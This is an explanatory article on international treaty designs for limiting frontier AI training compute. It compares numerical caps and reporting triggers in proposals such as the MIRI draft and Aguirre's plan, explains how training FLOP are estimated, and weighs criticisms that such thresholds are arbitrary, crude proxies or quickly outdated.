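# Process-first and numerical-threshold designs for international limits on frontier AI training

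## Training runs, compute and treaty terms

An international limit on frontier AI training is an agreement in which states restrict how much computation anyone under their jurisdiction may use to train an AI model. Frontier training means training at or near the largest scale of its time, or training meant to produce the most capable models. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such agreements since 2023, and they disagree about, among other things, when to set the numerical limit.

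Suppose two states both want a limit. One proposes a single rule banning any training run above 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). The other asks why the limit should be that number rather than half or double it. It proposes a joint body that will set a limit within two years, with agreed voting rules and a right to information from both states.

The first proposal uses a numerical threshold, a stated quantity above which a rule applies. The second is a process-first design, in which the agreement sets out bodies, decision rules and duties to share information, and leaves the numbers to be decided later. If the number is in the text, both governments know from the first day what they have forbidden, but they have to choose it based on what they know at the time. If they leave the number for later, they may choose a better one, but training continues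 without limit in the meantime unless they add a temporary rule. They also need a default rule for what happens if the body has not agreed by the end of the two years.

As of December 2026, no international agreement in force limits the size of a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September covers incident alerts and sharing testing practices, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

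### What counts as a training run

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer sets the weights through training, which means feeding the model data, measuring how far its output is from the target, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. A training run is one continuous computation of this kind, or a linked series of them, that sets or changes the weights.

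Pre-training comes first and traditionally takes most of the computation. In this stage, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a huge body of text. Post-training is any training that follows. The developer may train the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training reinforces the behavior that led to success. Inference is the use of the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program, and it does not change the model's weights.

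Treaty drafters have to decide where these stages begin and end, because a developer can rearrange them. If an agreement measured each computation separately, a company could split a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP into four parts, pass the weights from one part to the next, and stay under a limit of 10^26 throughout. The words "linked series" prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, explicitly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also classes all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which has a lower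 limit. Without such a clause, a developer could take the best model in existence when the agreement was signed and continue to improve it with a full new compute allowance.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes a disagreement over whether a threshold should cover pre-training alone or also post-training and inference. The question mattered little while pre-training took nearly all the computation. Reinforcement learning makes it harder to avoid, because the model has to generate many attempts before its weights change, and generating an attempt is technically inference. A finished model can also give better answers when its operator lets it compute for longer on each one, and a count of training operations does not include that extra computation.

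### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, while FLOP/s is the number of operations the chips perform per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. Just as a slow car can cover a long distance given enough time, a small cluster of chips can in principle complete a large training run.

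For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting steps. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how each parameter contributed to the error, so as to adjust it, costs about twice as much again, or 4. The estimate ignores some smaller items, such as the work of relating tokens to one another in a long text.

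Llama 3.1 405B, a dense language model that Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the inputs. It has 405 billion parameters and was pre-trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. The first state's cap of 10^26 FLOP is about 2.6 times as large, so it would have allowed this run. The cap restricts only the product of N and D, so a developer could use the same 10^26 FLOP to train a model with a trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens, or one with 400 billion parameters on about 42 trillion tokens.

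In the formula, N is the total parameter count only for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives the correct figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if N is the number in use. Using the full number gives 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 further.

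The same total can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the duration of the run. Nvidia's H100, the chip Meta used, performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format. Sixteen thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of that peak, which is close to what Meta reported, would complete Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in about 69 days and reach 10^26 in half a year. An outsider has some hope of learning the number of chips and the duration of the run, whereas the earlier formula requires the developer's plans.

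Because computing rate and total compute are linked, drafters can also limit one by limiting the other. Scher and colleagues would exempt clusters of up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, from monitoring. Even at full theoretical speed, the largest such cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the most their draft allows for a single run.

An agreement must also define what counts as an operation. Chips perform more operations per second when they calculate with shorter numbers. Scher and colleagues would count either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so that a developer can't lower its count by switching to an 8-bit format. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones.

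### Why proposals count compute

Scholefield and colleagues found that most proposals for international agreements regulate models by training compute. One reason is that a developer can estimate the compute before a large run starts, because it has to settle the model's size and the quantity of data by then. A government can therefore apply a rule before the model exists, whereas tests of the model's capabilities can't be run until it does.

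A frontier run also needs thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can supply. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe the bottlenecks in *How to Catch a GPU*: TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Algorithms and data have no comparable bottlenecks. Frontier runs are also so expensive that a high compute threshold would limit them without affecting universities and small companies.

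Researchers have found that models improve fairly predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute, and they call these patterns scaling laws. If more compute tends to bring more capability, and more capability brings more danger, then compute can serve as a proxy for danger, which nobody can measure directly.

This last connection is the weakest. Scaling laws summarise past observations and are not guaranteed to hold. They also describe a given set of methods. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less training compute, so a fixed quantity of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues expect this to happen under the limits they propose. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold should work as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it.

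The alternatives to compute also have problems. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, parameter count tracks compute but is harder to monitor, data quality has no standard measure, and a threshold based on expected capability would require someone to predict that capability. Compute's advantage is mostly practical, because a government can measure it early.

### Treaty terms

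A state that signs a treaty becomes a party by ratifying it, which means formally consenting after completing its own legal process, often including a vote in parliament. It takes on its full duties only once the treaty enters into force, usually after a set number of states have ratified.

The gap between a treaty's signature and its entry into force can be long. The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, and the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. Two years later, only the European Union had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report on the delay. In the meantime, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties still requires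 signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

A treaty binds only its parties. If two states agree on a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a company builds its next data centre in a third country, the limit does not bind that country's government. Scher and colleagues propose to address this by denying non-parties access to AI chips.

A treaty amendment normally binds only the parties that accept it, and it often requires a new round of ratification. A number in the main text is therefore slow to change, so drafters who expect to revise one tend to put it in an annex or let a technical body set it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of such a body could change the FLOP thresholds immediately in an emergency. To remain in force after thirty days, the change would need approval from an executive council whose initial members would be the United States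 and China.

States can also spread their commitments over several treaties. A framework convention sets out general duties and institutions, and later treaties under it, called protocols, add specific duties, often with numerical limits. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) proposes this structure for AI, including a protocol on global safety and security risks. An older example is the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, in force since 1983, whose protocol on blinding lasers bans one narrowly defined type of weapon. A state can join a convention without joining a particular protocol, so agreement on the general text does not guarantee that any state will accept the specific limit.

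The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party lawfully withdraw on three months' notice, with a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision. North Korea invoked that clause in 2003. A notice period gives less protection when a state can quickly do what the treaty prohibited after leaving. At the efficiency assumed above, a state with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. With the same notice period, the other parties to a treaty limiting training would have roughly four months between the notice and the finished model.

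### Caps and reporting triggers

The first state's rule is a cap, a numerical threshold above which the agreement forbids training. A reporting trigger is a threshold above which a developer must declare the run, accept monitoring or obtain a licence, and may then go ahead. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains both. It forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and requires neither below 10^22. The compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in the revoked American order are triggers, because they impose duties on developers of large models but don't forbid any model for its size.

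A compute threshold can be a trigger, above which a training run must be reported, or a cap, above which it is prohibited. People often quote the two side by side, such as 10^25 in a statute and 10^24 in a treaty draft, as if they were competing proposals for the same limit. Parties can tolerate a rougher estimate for a trigger than for a cap because errors in a trigger do less harm. If the threshold is too low, a trigger requires paperwork for a harmless run, while a cap prohibits the run. Setting the threshold too high is worse in both cases, because a trigger then leaves the authorities unaware of a dangerous run and a cap makes that run lawful.

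A licence requirement is formally a trigger rather than a cap, because it forbids nothing in advance. But it works as a cap if the authority refuses every application, and only as a duty to report if the authority grants them all. Its strictness therefore depends less on the numerical threshold than on who issues the licences and by what standard, which the second state wanted to settle first.

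## Proposed numerical caps and how their numbers were chosen

Caps in published proposals for an international agreement range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP per training run. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and listed a cap for four of them. The other four, by teams led by Akash Wasil, Ben Harack, Mauricio Baker and Aaron Scher, are studies of how states could verify an agreement, and they do not specify a cap.

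The lowest cap in the comparison, 10^24, comes from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two proposals share the highest cap, 10^27. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is an essay in which the physicist Aguirre argues that governments should prevent the development of superintelligence, and *A Narrow Path* (2025) is a plan by Andrea Miotti and co-authors. The comparison gives a cap of 10^25 for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of chip controls and supply-chain rules that governments could use to halt large training runs. The comparison omits an earlier draft treaty with a cap of 10^24, published in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

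| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Reporting, monitoring or licensing from | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | No possession or use of models above the cap |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Clusters larger than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP in the comparison; no figure adopted in their chapter on thresholds | No figure adopted there | Various controls built into chips |
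| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP, including compute spent on running the model | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | Models may not run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path*, as listed in the comparison | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | A strict limit of 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Four verification studies | Open | Open | |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is doubtful because the comparison lists a prohibition, while their chapter on thresholds describes a reporting trigger. They give 10^25 as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals often cite, and describe it as a ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny" when a developer crosses it. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the list may record what the group had in mind. But they don't commit to a number in the chapter, and they later leave a governance body to define the permitted FLOP. On that reading, only three of the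 eight proposals name a cap.

Unlike the others, Aguirre's cap applies to all the compute that goes into a model's output, both in training and in producing an answer. His limit of 10^20 FLOP/s restricts how fast a finished model may run, and corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at full speed. He would require reports from 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s.

### The MIRI draft

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to the agreement's technical body before it starts, and provide the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse. The developer may use only training methods from an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and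 it can order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. The technical body may also allow exceptions to the cap for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

The lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released the weights of many of them. The MIRI authors don't think governments could stop people from using weights that anyone can download, but they think governments could prevent large modifications. Their draft therefore lets people keep using these models and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP.

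*Article IV*, a version of the training article on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, has the same three thresholds as the draft by Scher and colleagues but a looser procedure. If the authority does not respond to a report within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, unless the authority has asked for more time. Exceptions need a two-thirds vote of an executive council. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the authority's silence never counts as consent, and either the United States or China can veto an exception.

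The MIRI draft cites precedent for using a numerical limit. A number prevents disputes over how each party interprets a verbal description. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. There is also precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the displacement of warships at a level that forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. The MIRI draft is less strict in this respect, because it limits future training but lets existing models stay in use.

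### Why 10^24

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of numbers in more detail. MIRI's researchers call the thresholds their current best guess and expect negotiators to deliberate much further.

The MIRI researchers start from existing models. Models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless, and the researchers don't think the frontier models of 2025 were dangerous in the sense that concerns them, though these were trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. On this evidence alone, a cap at the 2025 frontier would have been defensible. They set the cap lower because they thought the frontier might be close to dangerous capabilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence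 that AI was speeding up research inside the companies. The researchers considered it plausible that AI systems would do frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years. These judgements are based on the models of 2025, and negotiators would have to make them again for the models of 2026.

A larger part of the argument is that nobody knows how much training compute it would take to produce superintelligence, or an AI that could replace human AI researchers. Scaling laws only relate pre-training compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. To derive a cap from them, someone would have to connect loss to test scores, and then test scores to real-world capabilities. MIRI regards the second step as notoriously difficult. Such forecasts might become reliable if a halt on research were in place and working, because algorithms and data would then largely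 stop changing. MIRI compares the current situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. This comparison supports a low cap, but it gives less reason to choose 10^24 in particular.

The researchers openly call both thresholds gambles. The 10^24 cap is a bet that nobody can build superintelligence with that much compute using the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. Inspectors don't check which methods developers use below 10^22, so the lower threshold is a bet that even illicit improvements would not be enough at that scale. If secret research cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, unmonitored runs would take a little over four years to close the 100-fold gap and match what a 10^24 run could achieve at the start.

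Algorithmic progress could also weaken a cap before the agreement takes effect. The MIRI researchers imagined a delay of one to two years, and they cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. They suspect that the recent rate is faster. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed cap. At the threefold rate, a developer could match it with 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and about 4.4 × 10^23 after two, which is below the cap.

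This is also why Scher and colleagues combine the cap with restrictions on research. Progress can come in sudden jumps that average rates don't show. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, gave a 7.2-fold saving in compute by itself, equal to nearly two years of typical progress. A few such discoveries would make any fixed cap far too high. The choice of 10^24 depends on governments being able to suppress most of this research, which is much more intrusive than counting operations.

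The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is meant to keep hobbyists and ordinary computer users from breaking the rules by accident. A run of that size would occupy 16 H100s for about a week, and very few individuals own that much hardware, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. The cap itself, 10^24 FLOP, would affect more than the handful of leading developers. MIRI estimates that a run at the cap would cost around a million dollars, which many other companies could afford.

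The researchers describe the main goal as letting the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe, and they accept that an unnecessarily low cap would waste a huge amount of value. Their draft reduces this loss by keeping existing models in use and allowing exceptions for specific applications. The remaining loss is mostly that general models would stop improving. They accept it because they think setting the cap too high would be the worse error. Parties can raise a cap that proves too low, but they may be unable to contain a dangerous AI that appears under a cap that was too high.

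A higher cap would be easier to monitor, since a run with 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one with 1,000. The MIRI researchers considered this but gave it little weight.

### The reasons for higher caps

Aguirre explains 10^27 by noting that it was larger than any previous training run, and says a larger or smaller number might be justified once researchers better understand how capability grows with compute. He treats the cap specifically as a backstop against a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves into superintelligence, so he wants a hard limit that is as unambiguous as possible and that rival states can verify.

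He doesn't expect the cap to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level without supervision. He calls a compute limit a blunt tool that would probably still allow AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption, unless the limit were quite low. To deal with AGI, he would make developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence strictly liable for harm, even if nobody could prove negligence. Regulators would also issue licences on the basis of safety cases, with tougher requirements for more capable systems.

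A high cap also has practical advantages. It would affect only a few major companies, and hardware makers could help enforce it with security features that many chips already have. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable AI systems followed the trend in a study he cites on image recognition, where the compute needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP three years from now would match the performance of a run of about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP today.

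Miotti gave little reason for the figures in his 2023 treaty. He called them imperfect proxies and expected them to fall as algorithms improved. Above the lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. The treaty also prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence by name, regardless of the compute used. It is harsher than the MIRI draft in requiring states to prohibit the possession and use of systems above the cap. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so on its face the treaty would have required people to stop using it.

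In Koopmanschap and Barten's list, the cap in Miotti's later plan is a thousand times higher than in the earlier one. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a cap, so they can't explain the increase. A more likely explanation is that the later plan has less need for a low cap, because an authority would already decide whether each large run may proceed. Developers would need a licence from 10^25 FLOP upwards, and Aguirre describes the plan as directing all frontier development through a single international entity.

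Al Ramiah and colleagues focus more on how to adjust a threshold than on where to set it initially. In their proposal, an expert panel would lower it when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than its predecessors needed. They would leave a substantial safety margin because tests of AI capabilities are still imprecise. They give the usual practical reasons for using compute, none of which supports 10^25 over any other figure.

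### Why the caps differ by a factor of a thousand

A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^27 in nearly ten months. The MIRI draft would prohibit a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, while Aguirre's plan would not require the developer to report it, provided the hardware stayed below his limit on computing speed.

Scher and colleagues, like Aguirre, think that superintelligence could arrive soon and that nobody would be able to control it. But they propose different numbers, mainly because they want the cap to serve different purposes.

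MIRI's proposal is meant to hold general AI roughly where it is until researchers have learned to make superintelligence safe, which by its estimate could take decades. It would halt progress before AI systems can automate AI research, since such systems could find better algorithms and undermine the limits on hardware. A cap above the frontier would not achieve this, because developers would keep training more capable models until they reached it. Aguirre wants the cap to prevent only the final runaway to superintelligence, and relies on liability and licensing before that point. If he wanted the cap to prevent AGI too, his own argument implies that it would have to be lower.

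Aguirre and the MIRI researchers also disagree about where the danger lies. Aguirre thinks a hard cap, together with his limit on running speed, can likely prevent runaway superintelligence. Since he would start the cap at 10^27 FLOP, he must think developers using present methods are unlikely to reach superintelligence with less compute. The MIRI researchers think nobody knows enough to say that. If they were confident that superintelligence needed more than 10^27 FLOP, they would have reason to raise their cap, because their stated goal is to allow the most advanced AI that is safe. A better way of counting operations would not bring the two sides closer, because they disagree about an objective and a forecast.

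Political difficulty probably widens the gap. When Aguirre proposed his cap, no company had yet done anything it would have prohibited, whereas the MIRI cap would stop every frontier developer from training its next model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist and suggest that states build up to it in stages.

### Domestic thresholds

The figures in domestic law all trigger duties rather than cap training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer can argue that it does not. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.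 Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without going through the full legislative process.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a much smaller model of this kind might help someone create a dangerous pathogen. These requirements ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

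Two states have since adopted the 10^26 threshold in their laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents.

The European trigger is ten times the MIRI cap, and the American trigger is a hundred times the MIRI cap. A lower trigger would have imposed duties on many companies whose models gave little cause for concern.

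### Existing models against the thresholds

The MIRI cap is below the training compute of several open models from 2025. Besides DeepSeek-R1, Scher and colleagues mention gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI released that August, and give an estimate of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for its training. Under their agreement, a developer could not lawfully train either model from scratch. Both models fall below the European trigger, and the one trained with more compute used a two-hundredth of what Aguirre would allow.

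The older Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 38 times the compute the MIRI cap allows. That is well above the European trigger but below the American one. A single allowance of 10^27 FLOP would cover training 26 such models.

These comparisons are possible because the developers published enough about the models for others to estimate the compute. There are no public estimates for the closed models that leading companies released in 2026, so outsiders can't tell which exceed 10^26 FLOP or how close any comes to 10^27.

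## Five ways a threshold can be arbitrary

Critics of a cap such as 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP often call the number arbitrary, which can mean five different things. Some think any exact line is arbitrary (line-drawing). Others object to counting compute at all (poor proxy), or expect the number to be out of date within a few years (ageing). A government might complain that the number suits a rival that is already ahead (unfairness), or that it had no part in choosing the number (lack of authority). These objections need separate answers, because a change that meets one can leave the others unanswered. If the parties lower a cap every year, for example, they deal with ageing, but compute may still be the wrong thing to count.

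### Line-drawing

A rule should treat like cases alike. A training run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP is not noticeably more dangerous than one of 1.0 × 10^24, yet a cap of 10^24 forbids the larger run and permits the smaller. Moving the cap doesn't help, because a cap at any level will separate some nearly identical runs.

With compute, the difference between a run just under the cap and one just over it is especially small. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, which is one of the slower published estimates, a developer could gain as much by waiting a month as by using 10 per cent more compute. Training compute also can't be measured as exactly as the cap is stated. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a defence of such thresholds from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, noted that there was no standard method for measuring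 it. They would count only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total in the models they knew of, but in one large case it added about 14 per cent. With an addition of that size, a pre-training run of 0.95 × 10^24 FLOP would be under a cap of 10^24 FLOP if the parties counted only pre-training, but over it if they also counted fine-tuning.

Speed limits have the same defect. A car at 71 miles per hour is hardly more dangerous than a car at 70, but few people conclude that roads should have no limit. If the law only banned driving dangerously fast, drivers would have to guess what speed that meant, and the police would decide afterwards. Most countries also set an age of majority, usually 18, although nobody acquires adult judgement overnight. Japan lowered its from 20 to 18 in 2022, and both ages were defensible. In these cases there is good reason to draw a line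 somewhere within a range, but no reason to prefer one exact point to its neighbour. Legislators pick a point anyway because everyone benefits from knowing where the line is.

This justifies choosing 10^24 over 1.1 × 10^24, but not over 10^25, a much more important choice for developers and for safety. To make that choice, negotiators need evidence about danger, or at least a view on how much risk to accept.

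Treaty negotiators have a further reason to prefer some numbers to others. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described informal experiments in which people tried to match each other's choices without communicating. When he asked them to divide $100 into two piles, 36 of 41 split it evenly. When he asked where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place or time, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. These answers have no special merit except that each person expects the others to think of them too.

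Schelling thought that conspicuous points matter in open bargaining too. A negotiator who gives up a round number for a slightly different one has no obvious place to stop. If the parties allow a run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP because it is practically the same as the limit of 1.0 × 10^24, they will have no better reason to refuse 1.2 and then 1.3. So, because there is no natural boundary near 10^24, the parties have a reason to keep the conventional one once they have agreed on it.

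All the caps in the published proposals are powers of ten, and so are most of the thresholds in law. Pistillo and colleagues describe an exception in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its final version set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a large model, and combined its main threshold of 10^26 with a compute cost of more than $100 million. Powers of ten are easy to agree on, but they are coarse. A party that wants to tighten a cap of 10^24 slightly must either argue for 10^23, which is ten times lower, or propose a less conspicuous number that is harder to agree on.

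Schelling also argued that limits are most stable when they mark a difference in kind. Two armies can tacitly agree to use no gas much more easily than they can agree on an amount. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on all training, which goes further than any of the proposals. Miotti's treaty prohibits superintelligence by name, which is also a difference in kind, but inspectors can't check whether a system is superintelligent before it exists.

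### Poor proxy

A limit on training is meant to prevent dangerous AI, but compute is only loosely related to danger, so a cap on compute will forbid some harmless models and permit some dangerous ones.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued against the thresholds in the American executive order and the EU's AI Act soon after they were introduced. She pointed out that neither law justified its number, and that no model then in use met the American one. She thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Some known harms, such as toxic output and leaks of memorised private data, grow with scale, but they appear in models far below either threshold.

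Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Comparing parameters exaggerates the saving in compute, because developers often train small models on more data. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, that gives roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Llama took about a fifth of the compute. The example still supports Hooker's argument, because a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have permitted Llama and forbidden the weaker Falcon.

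Hooker also warned that training compute doesn't capture improvements that come from elsewhere. This matters more now that companies have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article by a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, lists a roughly 10-fold gain for early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. A developer who gets that gain at little cost can train a model just under the cap and make it equivalent to one trained far above it.

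Extra inference compute can have a similar effect. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that it could make a model below a training threshold as capable as one above it. A model as capable as GPT-4 might be unable to use most of the extra compute if given 100,000 times the usual amount, but results from the ARC Prize, which runs a test of reasoning, showed a system still improving after a 10,000-fold increase. Drafters could count inference compute too, as Aguirre does, but whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend on how people used it.

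In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) object more broadly that American security policy concentrates on large language models when much of the military danger comes from small, specialised systems. The Ukrainian armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models. These run on small Nvidia computers with around a fourteenth of the power of an H200, one of the company's data-centre chips. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun contains training data for systems that locate radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. None of the proposed caps would affect such systems. Gupta and Reddie would identify AI weapons by their intended use and capabilities, and would test directly for dangerous capabilities, regardless of compute.

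These examples are good evidence that a cap on frontier training would not control military AI in general. They are weaker evidence against the caps Aguirre and MIRI propose, which are meant to stop superintelligence, because nobody expects a small targeting model to become superintelligent. Biology is a harder case for defenders of a cap. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, and that little research exists on how their abilities grow with scale. A developer could stay well under 10^24 FLOP and still build a tool that helps someone design a pathogen.

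Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Like Pistillo and colleagues, they defend it only as an initial filter, and they criticise Hooker for neglecting this use. Compute suits this purpose partly because it is hard to game, since a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a less capable model. Other fields use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. The number of users is a poor measure of how harmful a platform is, but regulators can use it to decide which platforms to examine.

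This is a good defence of reporting triggers, but it does not extend easily to caps. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light requirements, that tests of the model's capabilities should then determine what the developer must do, and that developers should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. A cap rules this out because it stops developers from training the model they would need to test. Heim and Koessler add that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, other things being equal, which favours Aguirre's 10^27 over MIRI's 10^24. In 2024 they described a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 as very cautious, and they were considering duties such as reporting and evaluation, not a ban.

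Supporters of a cap therefore need another argument. MIRI argues that tests after training may come too late to contain a dangerous system. Its researchers also expect compute to track capability more closely under their agreement, because it would restrict research into better algorithms. The argument about late testing is reasonable if one model could cause an irreversible catastrophe. If the danger is that models gradually become more useful to criminals, governments can let developers train a model and then test it before release, so a cap is harder to justify.

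### Ageing

As algorithms improve, a run that obeys a fixed cap will eventually produce the kind of model the parties wanted to prevent. Finke (2026) likewise argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI would continue to advance through better data and algorithms even under a cap below the size of current training runs.

How quickly this happens depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run at the cap is as good as a run g^t times larger would have been at the start. It matches a run ten times the cap when

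g^t = 10, or t = 1 / log10(g)

If g is 3, log10(g) is about 0.48 and t is 2.1 years. The size of the cap does not appear in the formula, so a cap of 10^27 becomes outdated as quickly as a cap of 10^24 if methods improve at the same rate at both scales.

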